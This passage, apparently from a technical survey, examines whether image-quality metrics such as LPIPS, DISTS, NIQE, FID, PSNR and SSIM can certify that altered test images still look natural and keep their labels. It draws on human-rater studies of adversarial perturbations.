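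The weights come from human comparisons. Zhang and colleagues distorted 64-by-64-pixel patches of photographs in two ways each and asked people recruited online which version was closer to the original. Each answer took about three seconds. The distortions included noise, blur, compression, colour shifts and warping, as well as the output of 96 small networks trained to reconstruct damaged images. Using about 300,000 of the 484,000 judgements collected, they fitted weights that let a small additional network predict people's choices from each version's distance to the original. No weight may be negative, since a larger difference in a feature should never reduce the measured distance between two images. For AlexNet, one of the networks they used, about half of the 1,152 weights were zero.

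People do not fully agree on such comparisons. If four raters out of five prefer one version, a metric that picks it gets 80% credit, but a typical rater agrees with a randomly chosen rater only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tested the metrics on the output of real programs for sharpening, colouring and interpolating images, which had played no part in the fitting:

| Judge | Agreement with people |
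|---|---|
| Another person | 69.5% |
| AlexNet features with fitted weights | 65.3% |
| AlexNet features with equal weights | 65.0% |
| AlexNet retrained throughout on the judgements | 64.3% |
| Pixel distance | 60.3% |
| SSIM | 59.8% |

Guessing would give 50%. Most of LPIPS's advantage comes from the features, and the fitted weights add little. Retraining the whole network improved its agreement with human judgments on the kinds of distortion it had trained on but reduced it on these new ones. This is a concern for testers because a generator's images may contain kinds of changes missing from the human data.

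LPIPS comes closest to measuring imperceptible change. In a second experiment, people saw an original patch and a distorted one for a second each and said whether the two were the same. Methods that did well on the first task usually also did well on this one (correlation 0.928). Neither experiment yields a distance below which people stop noticing a change, so a tester has to find that threshold separately, and it will depend on which network supplies the features.

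The human data contain much less information about labels. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to keep the meaning of the picture from influencing the comparison, and participants did not have to name what a patch showed. Averaging over positions also reduces the effect of local changes. If changing a speed-limit sign from 30 to 80 affects 1% of the positions in a street scene, it adds only a hundredth of the distance that the same change would add across the whole picture.

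### DISTS: allowing texture to change

*Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) describes LPIPS as a weighted MSE between normalised feature maps. Like MSE, LPIPS compares matching positions. If a lawn is photographed again from a metre to the left, it looks the same, but LPIPS can register a difference because the blades of grass are in different places.

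*Image Quality Assessment: Unifying Structure and Texture Similarity* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compares a picture of grass with a compressed copy and with a fresh sample of the same grass. People preferred the fresh sample, but PSNR, SSIM, VIF and LPIPS all rated the compressed copy higher.

Their metric, deep image structure and texture similarity (DISTS), takes feature maps from VGG, another classification network, and adds the original pixels as an extra layer. It applies the two parts of SSIM's formula to each whole map instead of to small windows. The brightness part, which compares averages, gives a texture score l, and the combined contrast-structure part gives a structure score s. Rearranging a texture leaves the averages almost unchanged, so l stays high even when s falls. The distance is 1 minus a weighted sum of all the l and s values.

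Ding and colleagues fitted the weights in DISTS both to match human quality ratings and to give a small distance between any two patches cut from the same texture image. The ratings covered 81 photographs, each with 25 kinds of distortion at five strengths. In a test with ten textures and ten raters, the rank correlation with the raters' judgments was 0.91 for DISTS, 0.39 for LPIPS and 0.31 for SSIM. DISTS did about as well as LPIPS on the patch comparisons collected for LPIPS, though it was not trained on them.

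Two images can therefore differ visibly and still have a low DISTS distance, which suggests that they show the same surfaces and objects. This makes DISTS a candidate for checking label preservation in photographs, where the exact position of each leaf does not affect the class. But in small print or handwriting, people read the arrangement of the marks. The texture term hardly changes when a stroke moves to another part of the image, so only the structure term can reflect the change.

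### BRISQUE and NIQE: scoring an image without a seed

The no-reference metrics BRISQUE and NIQE rest on a regularity in photographs. Take a greyscale image, subtract from each pixel the average brightness around it, and divide by the local contrast:

normalised value = (pixel − local average) / (local standard deviation + 1).

In an undistorted photograph, the histogram of these values is close to a bell curve. Blur makes the peak sharper, and noise changes the tails. *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain* (Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik, 2012) introduces a quality score called BRISQUE based on these changes. The method fits a flexible bell-shaped curve to the histogram and records its shape and width. It also multiplies each normalised value by its neighbour in four directions (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals) and fits a curve with four parameters to each set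 of products. This gives 18 numbers, and repeating the procedure at half the resolution brings the total to 36.

A regression program then learns to predict human ratings from the 36 numbers. Mittal and colleagues used the same 779 distorted images that Sheikh and Bovik had used for VIF. Over 1,000 random splits into training and test images, the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.94, against 0.91 for SSIM, even though SSIM compares each distorted image with its original.

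On a second database the correlation was 0.90, but the test covered only the four of 17 distortions that BRISQUE had been trained on, and it excluded one of the 25 source images because that image was artificial. Zhang, Zhang and Bovik (2015), in *A Feature-Enriched Completely Blind Image Quality Evaluator*, warn that a metric trained on one set of distortions gives unpredictable and probably inaccurate scores on others.

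NIQE, the natural image quality evaluator, avoids that training. It computes similar statistics on many patches of undistorted photographs and summarises them by their average ν₁ and covariance matrix Σ₁. It does the same for the patches of the test image, giving ν₂ and Σ₂, and the score is

D = √[(ν₁ − ν₂)ᵀ ((Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2)⁻¹ (ν₁ − ν₂)].

The score is the gap between the two averages, measured relative to how much the statistics normally vary, and lower is better. LIVE's *No Reference Image and Video Quality Assessment*, an overview from the Texas laboratory that developed both metrics, calls NIQE completely blind because it was built without human ratings or distorted images. Zhang, Zhang and Bovik point out that a single summary of the whole test image loses local information, so they prefer to score each patch separately and average the results.

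Of the four meanings of "natural", realism is the closest to what these metrics measure, but they judge it by a fixed standard. Mittal and colleagues call an image natural if it comes straight from an optical camera, with no artificial processing on a computer. Realism in a test depends instead on the system's own source of images, which might be a dashboard camera or a scanner. The two standards differ greatly for MNIST digits. In a wholly black area every normalised value is exactly 0, so the histogram of a good digit has a tall spike where a photograph's would have a bell curve. Adding random noise to the background would bring the histogram closer to a photograph's but make the digit look worse.

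Both metrics also measure almost nothing about an image's content. Rotating a photograph by 180 degrees leaves the set of normalised values and the products of neighbours unchanged, apart from small effects at the borders. The rotation turns a photographed house number 6 into a 9 but barely changes its score. Someone testing an animal classifier would likewise get an excellent score for a sharp photograph of a car.

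### The Fréchet distance: comparing whole sets

Researchers who build image generators often want to know whether the output as a whole resembles real images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for this purpose, to evaluate generative adversarial networks, which learn to make images by trying to fool a second network. To compute it, a program runs every image through Inception, a classification network trained on ImageNet, and keeps 2,048 features per image. It calculates the average and the covariance matrix of the features for the real set (μr, Σr) and for the generated set (μg, Σg). Then

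FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½),

where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For a single feature the formula reduces to (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)², the squared gap between the averages plus the squared gap between the standard deviations. A low value means that the two sets agree in their average features and in how those features vary together. That is evidence of realism for the set as a whole.

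The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) cannot be turned into a test for one image. A single image has no spread, so its covariance matrix is zero and the formula becomes ‖x − μr‖² + Tr(Σr), where x is the image's feature vector and μr and Σr are the mean and covariance of the reference images' features. The second term is the same for every image, so images are ranked only by their distance from the mean, and a genuine but unusual photograph would score worse than a bland one.

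A good score for a batch of images is weak evidence about any one of them. Suppose one feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both the real and generated sets. Replacing 1% of the generated images with unreadable ones whose values centre on 3, with the same spread, raises the generated average to 0.03 and the standard deviation to 1.044, so the distance between the sets is 0.0028. Shifting every image by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which people might not notice, would have the same effect. The distance also depends only on averages and covariances, so a generated set in which half the values are −1 and half are 1 would match the real set perfectly on this feature.

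Small samples push the distance up. If the generated images come from the same source as the real ones, the true distance is 0. But the averages of a finite sample differ slightly from the true averages, and since the formula cannot go below 0, any such error raises the distance. If the real set's statistics are known exactly, a sample of n images adds Tr(Σg)/n on average through the first term alone.

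The covariance term is usually the larger problem. Suppose the 2,048 features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. A sample of 1,000 images can vary in at most 999 independent directions, so its covariance matrix shows no variation in the other 1,049. Each of these adds 1 to the distance, so even a perfect generator would score at least 1,049. With 50,000 images, it would still score about 21. Inception's features are correlated and have unequal variances, so the actual numbers differ, but the bias is still upward. This also holds for an imperfect generator, because sampling error on average lowers the square-root term, which the formula subtracts.

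A tester with 300 failures therefore cannot compare their FID with a published score based on 50,000 images. Using equal sample sizes does not fully solve the problem, because a generator with more varied output has a larger Tr(Σg) and so a larger bias. The tester can estimate the bias by scoring 300 real images kept out of the reference set.

The table sets out what each measure needs and gives one image, or batch, that could pass when it should not.

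| Measure | Input | Fitted on | A good score means | What could still score well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIF | Image and seed | A model of photographs, with one constant set by hand | The seed's detail is still recoverable | A clear sky with an aeroplane pasted in |
| LPIPS | Image and seed | A classification network and about 300,000 comparisons of patches | The two images have similar features at matching positions | A street scene with its 30 sign changed to 80 |
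| DISTS | Image and seed | A classification network, quality ratings and texture images | The structure is similar and the textures are of the same kind | Small print scrambled into letter-like marks |
| BRISQUE | One image | Ratings of 779 images with five kinds of distortion | People would probably rate the picture quality highly | A sharp photograph of a car, given to an animal classifier |
| NIQE | One image | Undistorted photographs | The local statistics resemble those of clean photographs | A house number 6 turned upside down, still labelled 6 |
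| FID | Two large sets | A classification network; the tester supplies the real images | The sets have similar average features and similar variation | A batch of thousands that includes a few black images |

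## Theory: why closeness to an original is not naturalness

A tester who certifies images with a full-reference metric infers that a test image is natural because it is close to a natural seed. The earlier examples show that this inference fails for particular metrics. Several researchers have asked whether it would hold for a better one.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, distinguish between necessary and sufficient conditions for perceptual similarity. A distance below some threshold is *necessary* if every image that looks like the seed falls below the threshold. It is *sufficient* if every image below the threshold looks like the seed. A certificate requires a sufficient condition, because an insufficient one would also certify images that don't look like the seed.

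The shifted Einstein portrait already showed that a small pixel distance is not necessary. In a similar example from Sharif and colleagues, a small photograph of a horse still plainly shows the same horse after a slight rotation and shift, although at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values have changed.

To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and ran one study for each of three norms. L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is ordinary geometric distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. The images were MNIST digits or 32-by-32 colour photographs from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten labels for each. Some people saw originals, some saw images altered to fool a network, and others saw images altered by about the same amount to fool people as well.

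| Norm and images | Size of change | Correct on originals | Correct when altered to fool the network | Correct when altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6, out of a possible 55 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 10% of the pixel range | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. Pixel distance barely distinguishes these digits from the ones people read almost perfectly.

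The two CIFAR-10 studies also offer some evidence for SSIM. The researchers used high SSIM to search for images that people would still recognise, and low SSIM to search for misleading ones. At the same pixel distance, people did much better on the high-SSIM images. SSIM therefore carries information about labels that the norms lack.

That does not make it sufficient. Sharif and colleagues name SSIM and UQI as possible replacements for Lp norms but warn that such metrics may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Their examples use only SSIM, though UQI behaves much like it on most photographs. The rotated horse scores only 0.36 against its original, while two pictures of different animals score 0.89 and a portrait scores 0.95 after someone swaps in another person's face. Noisy copies of the same two originals score lower, at 0.77 and 0.87.

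Combining metrics helps only partly. Requiring an image to pass every metric means rejecting even more good images, while requiring it to pass just one means accepting any bad image that the weakest metric fails to catch.

These studies measured whether images kept their labels. If two groups disagree about what an image shows, the difference must be visible, but agreement does not prove that it is invisible. Sharif and colleagues caution that their results do not show that earlier attacks produced visible changes. The usual thresholds permit misleading images that a particular algorithm may never make, but a certificate based on the threshold alone has to cover every image the threshold permits.

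### Small changes that alter the class

Most attacks try to change how a network classifies an image without changing how people classify it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies the opposite case, in which people see a new class but the network's classification stays the same. In one of its examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but some networks still classify it as a 3.

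A test generator that compares the network's output with the seed's label would record a pass here, even though the network is wrong. If an image's class changes unnoticed, the test can therefore miss real faults as well as report false ones.

To make such images automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took an MNIST digit and searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. For the L0 version, they grouped the pixels that differed between the two digits into clusters and changed only some of the clusters. They also altered 50 digits by hand, in an editor that enforced the pixel limit. Forty people then labelled the results. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label.

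| Limit on the change | Found automatically | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, with about 26 pixels changed in the successful images | 55% | – |
| L∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

An L∞ limit of 0.4 lets every pixel change by up to 102 grey levels. At that limit, the hand-made changes altered the label more than twice as often as the automatic ones, so the risk of altering the label depends on both the limit and how the changes are found.

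The same images exposed a weakness in a mathematical certificate. The developers of one classifier had proved that, for at least 87% of MNIST test images, no change within the 0.4 limit could change its output from the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues found no error in the proof. On their 100 automatically generated images, the classifier matched the seed's label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof covers the network's behaviour within a given distance of an image, but it assumes that the correct label stays the same there.

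Tramèr and colleagues make a theoretical argument that applies to any distance, including LPIPS or SSIM turned into a distance. A distance is *aligned* with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They show that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance and one labelled example of each digit, a tester could label any new digit perfectly by picking the nearest example, and would no longer need seeds to know the right answer.

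Alignment, however, requires every readable 5 to be closer to the seed than any 6, which makes closeness both necessary and sufficient for an image to be a readable 5. A certificate needs only sufficiency, because a tester can tolerate a metric that rejects most good images as long as it accepts no bad ones.

### Accuracy and realism in image restoration

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that closeness to an original can conflict with realism. Their theorem concerns image restoration, in which a program receives a damaged picture and estimates the original. They compare two quantities. *Distortion* is the average distance between the estimate and the original under some full-reference metric. *Perceptual quality* depends on the difference d between the distribution of the program's outputs and the distribution of natural images, without comparing any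 output to its original.

The total variation distance, d, is one way to measure the difference between the distributions of real and restored images. If the two kinds of image are equally common, an ideal observer will correctly guess whether an image is real or restored with probability ½ + ½d. This probability is ½ when the distributions match and 1 when they do not overlap.

For each level of distortion D, let P(D) be the smallest difference from natural images that any program can achieve with average distortion of at most D. Blau and Michaeli proved that P(D) never rises as D rises, so for the best possible programs, a stricter limit on distortion either leaves realism unchanged or makes it worse. For common measures of the difference, the curve is also convex, so tightening the limit reduces realism most when distortion is already low. The result holds for any distortion metric.

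Suppose a pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and the damage has erased it completely. Guessing mid-grey every time gives the lowest possible MSE, 0.25, but no real pixel is grey, so an observer would spot every restored one. Guessing black or white at random reproduces the real distribution exactly, but the guess is wrong half the time, so the MSE is 0.5. Guessing 0.25 or 0.75 at random falls in between, with an MSE of 0.3125.

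These numbers fit a formula that *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) credits to Freirich and colleagues:

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)², for P between 0 and P*.

Here D(P) is the lowest MSE achievable when the outputs differ from real images by at most P in Wasserstein-2 distance. D* is the lowest MSE achievable without that limit, and P* is the distance from real images when the MSE is D*. In the example, D* is 0.25 and P* is 0.5, so halving the distance to 0.25 raises the MSE to 0.25 + 0.25² = 0.3125. Blau and Michaeli proved that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum MSE, and for the erased pixel it requires exactly twice.

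They saw the same conflict in practice. Programs that minimised MSE on very noisy MNIST digits produced blurry digits. They also compared 16 programs for enlarging photographs. Among those closest to the theoretical limit, better full-reference scores went with worse NIQE scores, even when the full-reference metric was VIF or a distance between network features. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2019) added a third quantity, a classifier's error rate on the restored signal, and proved that a program cannot minimise all three at once.

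Little of this applies to test generation. The theorem implies a tradeoff between low distortion and realism only when the program cannot recover the original from its input. A test generator usually has the seed and could return it unchanged, with no distortion and perfect realism, so the theorem does not require a tester to sacrifice one for the other. It also does not imply that a test image close to its seed looks unrealistic.

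It does apply to one step in some generators. When a tool compresses a seed into a latent vector and then decodes the vector, the decoder has to fill in whatever detail was lost. A decoder trained only to minimise pixel error is likely to produce some blur.

A low average distance from the seed images does not show that the test images, as a set, resemble real images. But testers do not necessarily want the distribution of test images to match that of real images. The photographs that a network misclassifies would differ as a set from photographs in general, even though each one is real.

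### Probability is not realism

*What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) defines a realistic image as a plausible sample from a chosen distribution P, such as that of photographs or MNIST digits. It explains why we cannot judge the realism of a single image by training a generative model on the system's own images and computing the probability it assigns to the new one.

The problem appears even with coin tosses. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is about seven times as probable as any particular sequence with 51 heads and 49 tails. But there are about 10²⁹ sequences with 51 heads and 49 tails, so a run of 100 heads should make us suspect the coin or the person tossing it.

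Theis notes that models of natural images generally assign a high probability to flat, featureless pictures. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest probability. They found blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which the search began, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a picture also raised its probability. A tester who accepted only high-probability images would therefore favour blank and blurry ones.

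Requiring a typical probability instead of a high one also fails. If the coin is fair, every sequence of ten tosses has the same probability, so by this test ten tails in a row is as typical as an irregular mixture.

Theis argues that both approaches ask how probable the image is if it came from P, when the tester wants to know whether it came from P at all. Answering that requires a comparison with other explanations. Theis proposes a *universal critic*:

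U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x).

The first term is the number of bits an ideal code for P needs to describe x. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A large U means x has a much simpler explanation than being a sample from P.

For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the first term is always 1,000 bits. An ordinary irregular sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so U is close to 0. A program that prints "heads" 1,000 times might need only 100 bits, so U would be about 900. A flat image fails for the same reason. The model gives it a high probability and therefore a short code, but an instruction to make every pixel the same grey is even shorter.

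No program can compute K(x) for every image, so the universal critic is an ideal rather than a usable metric. Theis points to a practical approximation, which replaces K(x) with the size of the image as a PNG file. This greatly reduced a known problem in outlier detection, where models trained on one image collection gave higher probabilities to images from another than to images from their own. But Theis warns that a score has to be much more robust when a search optimises against it.

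The ideal critic would also be stricter than people, since it would detect statistical flaws that nobody can see. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) uses this property in a theory of compression, where images that satisfy the universal critic also satisfy any weaker critic, including a human observer. But even this critic would not certify that an image still matches its original label, since an MNIST 5 changed into a clean 6 is still a realistic digit.

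### A guarantee within a fixed radius

Despite all these objections, a metric can certify a test image if every image within distance r of a particular seed is natural. Any test image within r of that seed is then natural, however the generator found it, so the false acceptance rate is zero. This holds for any metric and for each of the four meanings of "natural". The metric does not have to recognise digits, match the distribution of real images or rank large changes sensibly.

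Sharif and colleagues accept that thresholds lower than theirs might be enough. Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest change that gives each image a different class. A smaller change cannot turn a 5 into a 6, but it might still make the 5 unreadable.

The conclusion then depends on whether the supposition is true, which cannot be determined from the metric's formula. It depends on what people see, and that varies with the seed. If three seeds change class at distances of 2, 9 and 14, a radius that works for all of them must be below 2. One ambiguous seed can therefore make a common threshold almost useless. Sharif and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each image, but that requires either a reliable automatic method or a person examining every seed.

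*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) shows how a common radius can fail. The researchers attacked 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images within this radius, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Their best classifier got 2,629 of the attacked images wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labeled those 2,629 images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

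By this standard, 727 images were invalid, or 28% of the classifier's recorded errors. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human judges made the same wrong choice as the classifier. The panel of judges was small and not independent. The judges also misread some of the unaltered images, so the attack did not cause every failure. But their accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, so the limit was clearly unsafe for many seeds.

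The type of change matters as much as the seed. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs by an L2 distance of up to 30, compared with a typical distance of about 130 between two photographs. A distance of 30 corresponds to an MSE of about 389 on the 0–255 scale, somewhat higher than that of the brightened or blurred Einstein portraits. The researchers showed the images to 119 people for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose one of nine categories, such as dog or bird.

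Random changes of this size left people's answers stable, as did changes designed to fool an ordinary network. But when the changes were designed against a network trained to resist small perturbations, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes were designed to produce a particular new category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

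A tester who had measured the safe radius with random noise would have approved a distance of 30 and badly misjudged the robust network's images. Testers also cannot safely reuse a radius from one system under test on another, because a generator targeting a more robust classifier may have to make changes that people see as a different object, even if its limit stays the same.

The radius also depends on what "natural" means. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which people detected most images changed by 4 or more levels out of 255, and over 80% of those changed by 8. Many images within the usual limit may keep their label, but people can often see the changes.

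No experiment can check every image within a radius. Even if each pixel of an MNIST digit can change by at most one grey level, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, versions. People can label only a sample. Their labels support an estimated error rate for the seeds and generator in the study, but they do not prove that every image within the radius is safe without a separate reason to believe that no change of that size is visible, such as a known limit of human vision.

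## Experiments with human raters: small pixel changes

Finding out how large a change can be before people notice it requires human raters, and several research groups have run such experiments. In most of them, a rater sees a photograph and an altered copy and says how visible the difference is. The researchers then check which image-quality metric agrees best with the ratings. Most of the alterations are restricted perturbations, which limit how much the pixels can change.

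Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) reported an early experiment of this kind in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They applied six attacks at five strengths to each of 12 ImageNet photographs, which gave 360 altered images. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, eighteen people saw each altered image beside its original and rated the change from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The researchers compared the average ratings with fifteen metrics and three Lp norms, using rank correlation and linear correlation. Linear correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line.

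An older metric called most apparent distortion (MAD) had the best rank correlation, 0.973, followed by PSNR (0.958), SSIM (0.939) and UQI (0.907). L∞ had the lowest, 0.645.

Fezza and colleagues concluded that Lp norms are unsuitable for measuring how visible an attack is. Their results support this for L∞ but not for L2, which had the same rank correlation as PSNR, 0.958. The two correlations must match because PSNR and L2 always rank images of the same size in the same order.

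All these correlations make the metrics look more accurate than they are, because the attacks ranged from invisible changes to ruined images. For one attack, the strongest setting was 200 times the weakest. Suppose 360 images fall into five equal groups of increasing damage, and a metric always places images in the right group but orders them at random within it. Its rank correlation would still be about 0.96. If a tester's limit for acceptable damage fell inside one of the groups, the metric would do no better than chance at choosing which of that group's images to accept.

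### A larger dataset and a finer scale

Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran a much bigger test in 2024 for *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*. They applied twelve attacks, most at several strengths, to 400 clear photographs with varied subjects and textures. All the attacks targeted the same classifier. Some attacks spread faint noise over the whole picture, some changed a few pixels a great deal, and some used a generative model. The researchers kept the 10,586 images that changed the classifier's answer.

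The raters were 60 observers aged 22 to 30, divided into four groups of 15. Each group rated 100 of the photographs with all their altered versions, so every image has 15 ratings and each observer judged roughly 2,600 pairs.

Liu and colleagues objected to the usual five-grade scale because it puts every invisible change into a single grade. On their scale, an observer first looks at the original and altered images for five seconds. An observer who sees a difference gives a score below 80, in one of four bands that run from "very annoying" to "perceptible, but not annoying". Otherwise, the observer may open a difference map, a grey picture of how much each pixel has changed. The software multiplies the differences by 5, then by 10, 15 and 20, until the observer can see the change. The corresponding scores are 80, 85, 90 and 95, or 100 if the change never becomes visible.

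The average scores hide some disagreement among raters. The paper's confidence intervals suggest that individual scores for the same image typically had a standard deviation of 8 to 18 points, so an image that averages 85 may have looked altered to some raters. Before averaging, the researchers dropped every score outside the 95% confidence interval of the mean. With 15 scores, that interval extends only about half a standard deviation each way, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the rule removes about three in five. This barely changes the average, but it discards most of the evidence about raters who noticed changes that others missed.

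### Why PSNR did better than SSIM

The two studies agree on several points:

| Metric | Fezza and colleagues: linear | Rank | Liu and colleagues: linear | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.748 | 0.827 |
| UQI | 0.901 | 0.907 | – | – |
| VIF | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.804 | 0.808 |
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.818 | 0.868 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 | 0.741 | 0.885 |
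| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 | 0.292 | 0.657 |

The linear correlations are not comparable between the studies, because Fezza and colleagues fitted a curve to each metric first, while Liu and colleagues only rescaled the scores. MAD led in the smaller study but not in the larger one. PSNR beat SSIM in both, which fits poorly with the critique of MSE, since Wang and Bovik's Einstein portraits suggest that SSIM should do better.

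The portraits all had the same MSE but different kinds of damage, whereas these datasets contain many images with the same kind of damage in different amounts. One of the attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount. Liu and colleagues ran it at five settings, from 0.5% of the pixel range (a PSNR of about 46 decibels) to 8% (about 22 decibels). More noise of the same kind is easier to see, so PSNR should almost always rank those images in the right order.

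SSIM may perform worse because its score depends so heavily on the image content under the noise. People do see noise more easily on smooth surfaces, but the difference may be smaller than the formula implies.

The difference maps probably also helped PSNR, because they show the raw pixel differences it measures, without the texture that might hide them. The top fifth of the scale therefore favours pixel error by design. The maps cannot fully explain PSNR's lead, though, since Fezza and colleagues did not use any and PSNR still came out ahead.

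Even within this dataset, PSNR can rank images differently from people when the kind of change varies. Liu and colleagues show an FGSM image with a PSNR of 28.35 and an average rating of 33 out of 100. An image from an attack that distorts the picture's geometry has a lower PSNR, 27.36, but a higher rating, 58.

L∞ fails because changing one pixel from black to white gives the highest possible value, far above the value for FGSM noise covering the whole picture. Many attacks still use L∞ to set their limits.

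The same paper lists rank correlations for four older datasets, and there the order is reversed:

| Dataset | Altered images | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | 779 | 0.873 | 0.948 |
| CSIQ | 886 | 0.810 | 0.865 |
| TID2013 | 3,000 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| PIPAL | 25,850 | 0.255 | 0.340 |
| Liu and colleagues' attacked images | 10,586 | 0.885 | 0.827 |

LIVE, CSIQ and TID2013 contain images with traditional damage such as blur and compression. PIPAL adds the output of restoration programs, which remove noise or enlarge small pictures. Blau and Michaeli showed that such programs can produce a less realistic picture even when the pixel error is smaller. PSNR is almost useless for ranking restored images, and SSIM is not much better.

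PSNR is a reasonable way to rank the visibility of one family of noise, but many test generators change images in other ways. A tool that bends strokes or decodes an image from a latent vector is more like the restoration programs in PIPAL than like FGSM, so PSNR will probably score much lower than 0.885 on its images.

### Metrics retrained on attacked images

AHIQ, a learned metric that compares features from two neural networks, has a rank correlation of 0.852 on PIPAL. With its published weights, its linear and rank correlations on the attacked images were only 0.453 and 0.457, about half of PSNR's. After Liu and colleagues retrained it on part of their data, the correlations rose to 0.976 and 0.972.

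The paper's own metric, A2SM, reached correlations of 0.984 and 0.978. It passes the original and altered images through two networks, one suited to local detail and the other to the picture as a whole, and subtracts one image's features from the other's. It then scores each patch and takes a weighted average. Two modules adjust the differences according to how strong the change is in each patch and how important that patch is in the original. Without these modules the correlations were still 0.973 and 0.970, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on them. AHIQ's improvement suggests that the training data matter most.

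The researchers tested the retrained metrics on held-out photographs, but the attacks and the target classifier were the same as in training. When they trained A2SM on TID2013 instead, its rank correlation on the attacked images was 0.875, slightly below PSNR's. Training on PIPAL gave 0.767. The version trained on attacked images scored only 0.531 on PIPAL.

A tester whose generator alters images in a new way therefore cannot count on a figure close to 0.978. Changing the classifier may matter less. Liu and colleagues compared attacks on four standard networks and found that the pattern of the noise depended more on the attack than on the network, but Gaziv and colleagues' results with a robust network are a reason not to rely on that. Faint extra noise can also raise an A2SM score, so the metric's inventors advise against using it to guide an attack. PSNR largely avoids this problem because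 it is simple.

### LPIPS as a limit on attacks

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) makes the main case for using a learned metric as a limit. It starts with a true perceptual distance d* and a threshold ε* below which people cannot tell two images apart. This threshold may differ from image to image. Since nobody can compute d*, the paper uses the learned metric LPIPS instead. This is attractive because one limit could cover noise, bending, recolouring and compression, whereas an Lp norm would need a different limit for each.

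Laidlaw and colleagues attacked ImageNet photographs in seven ways, each at three limits on the size of the change. People recruited online saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image for a second. They said whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the images were identical, people answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

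For each attack and limit, the researchers compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of "different" answers. The linear correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet features. L2 did worse than LPIPS, even when LPIPS used an untrained network. This is consistent with PSNR's success elsewhere, because these seven attacks differ in type as well as strength.

The figure of 0.94 describes 21 averages, though, not individual images. Two of the attacks used LPIPS itself as the limit. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) takes a step towards misclassification and pulls the image back whenever it crosses the limit. The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) mostly relies on a penalty that grows once the image is over the limit. Their results make an uncomfortable comparison:

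| Attack and its three limits | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |
| Noise (L∞ of 2, 4 and 8 grey levels) | 7% | 11% | 39% |

At a limit of 0.5, people noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's. PPGD's changes may stay further below the limit, which would explain some of the gap, but a tester who relies on a limit has to accept every image that meets it. At the same limit, against a classifier trained to resist LPA, LPA succeeded on 98% of images and PPGD on 69%.

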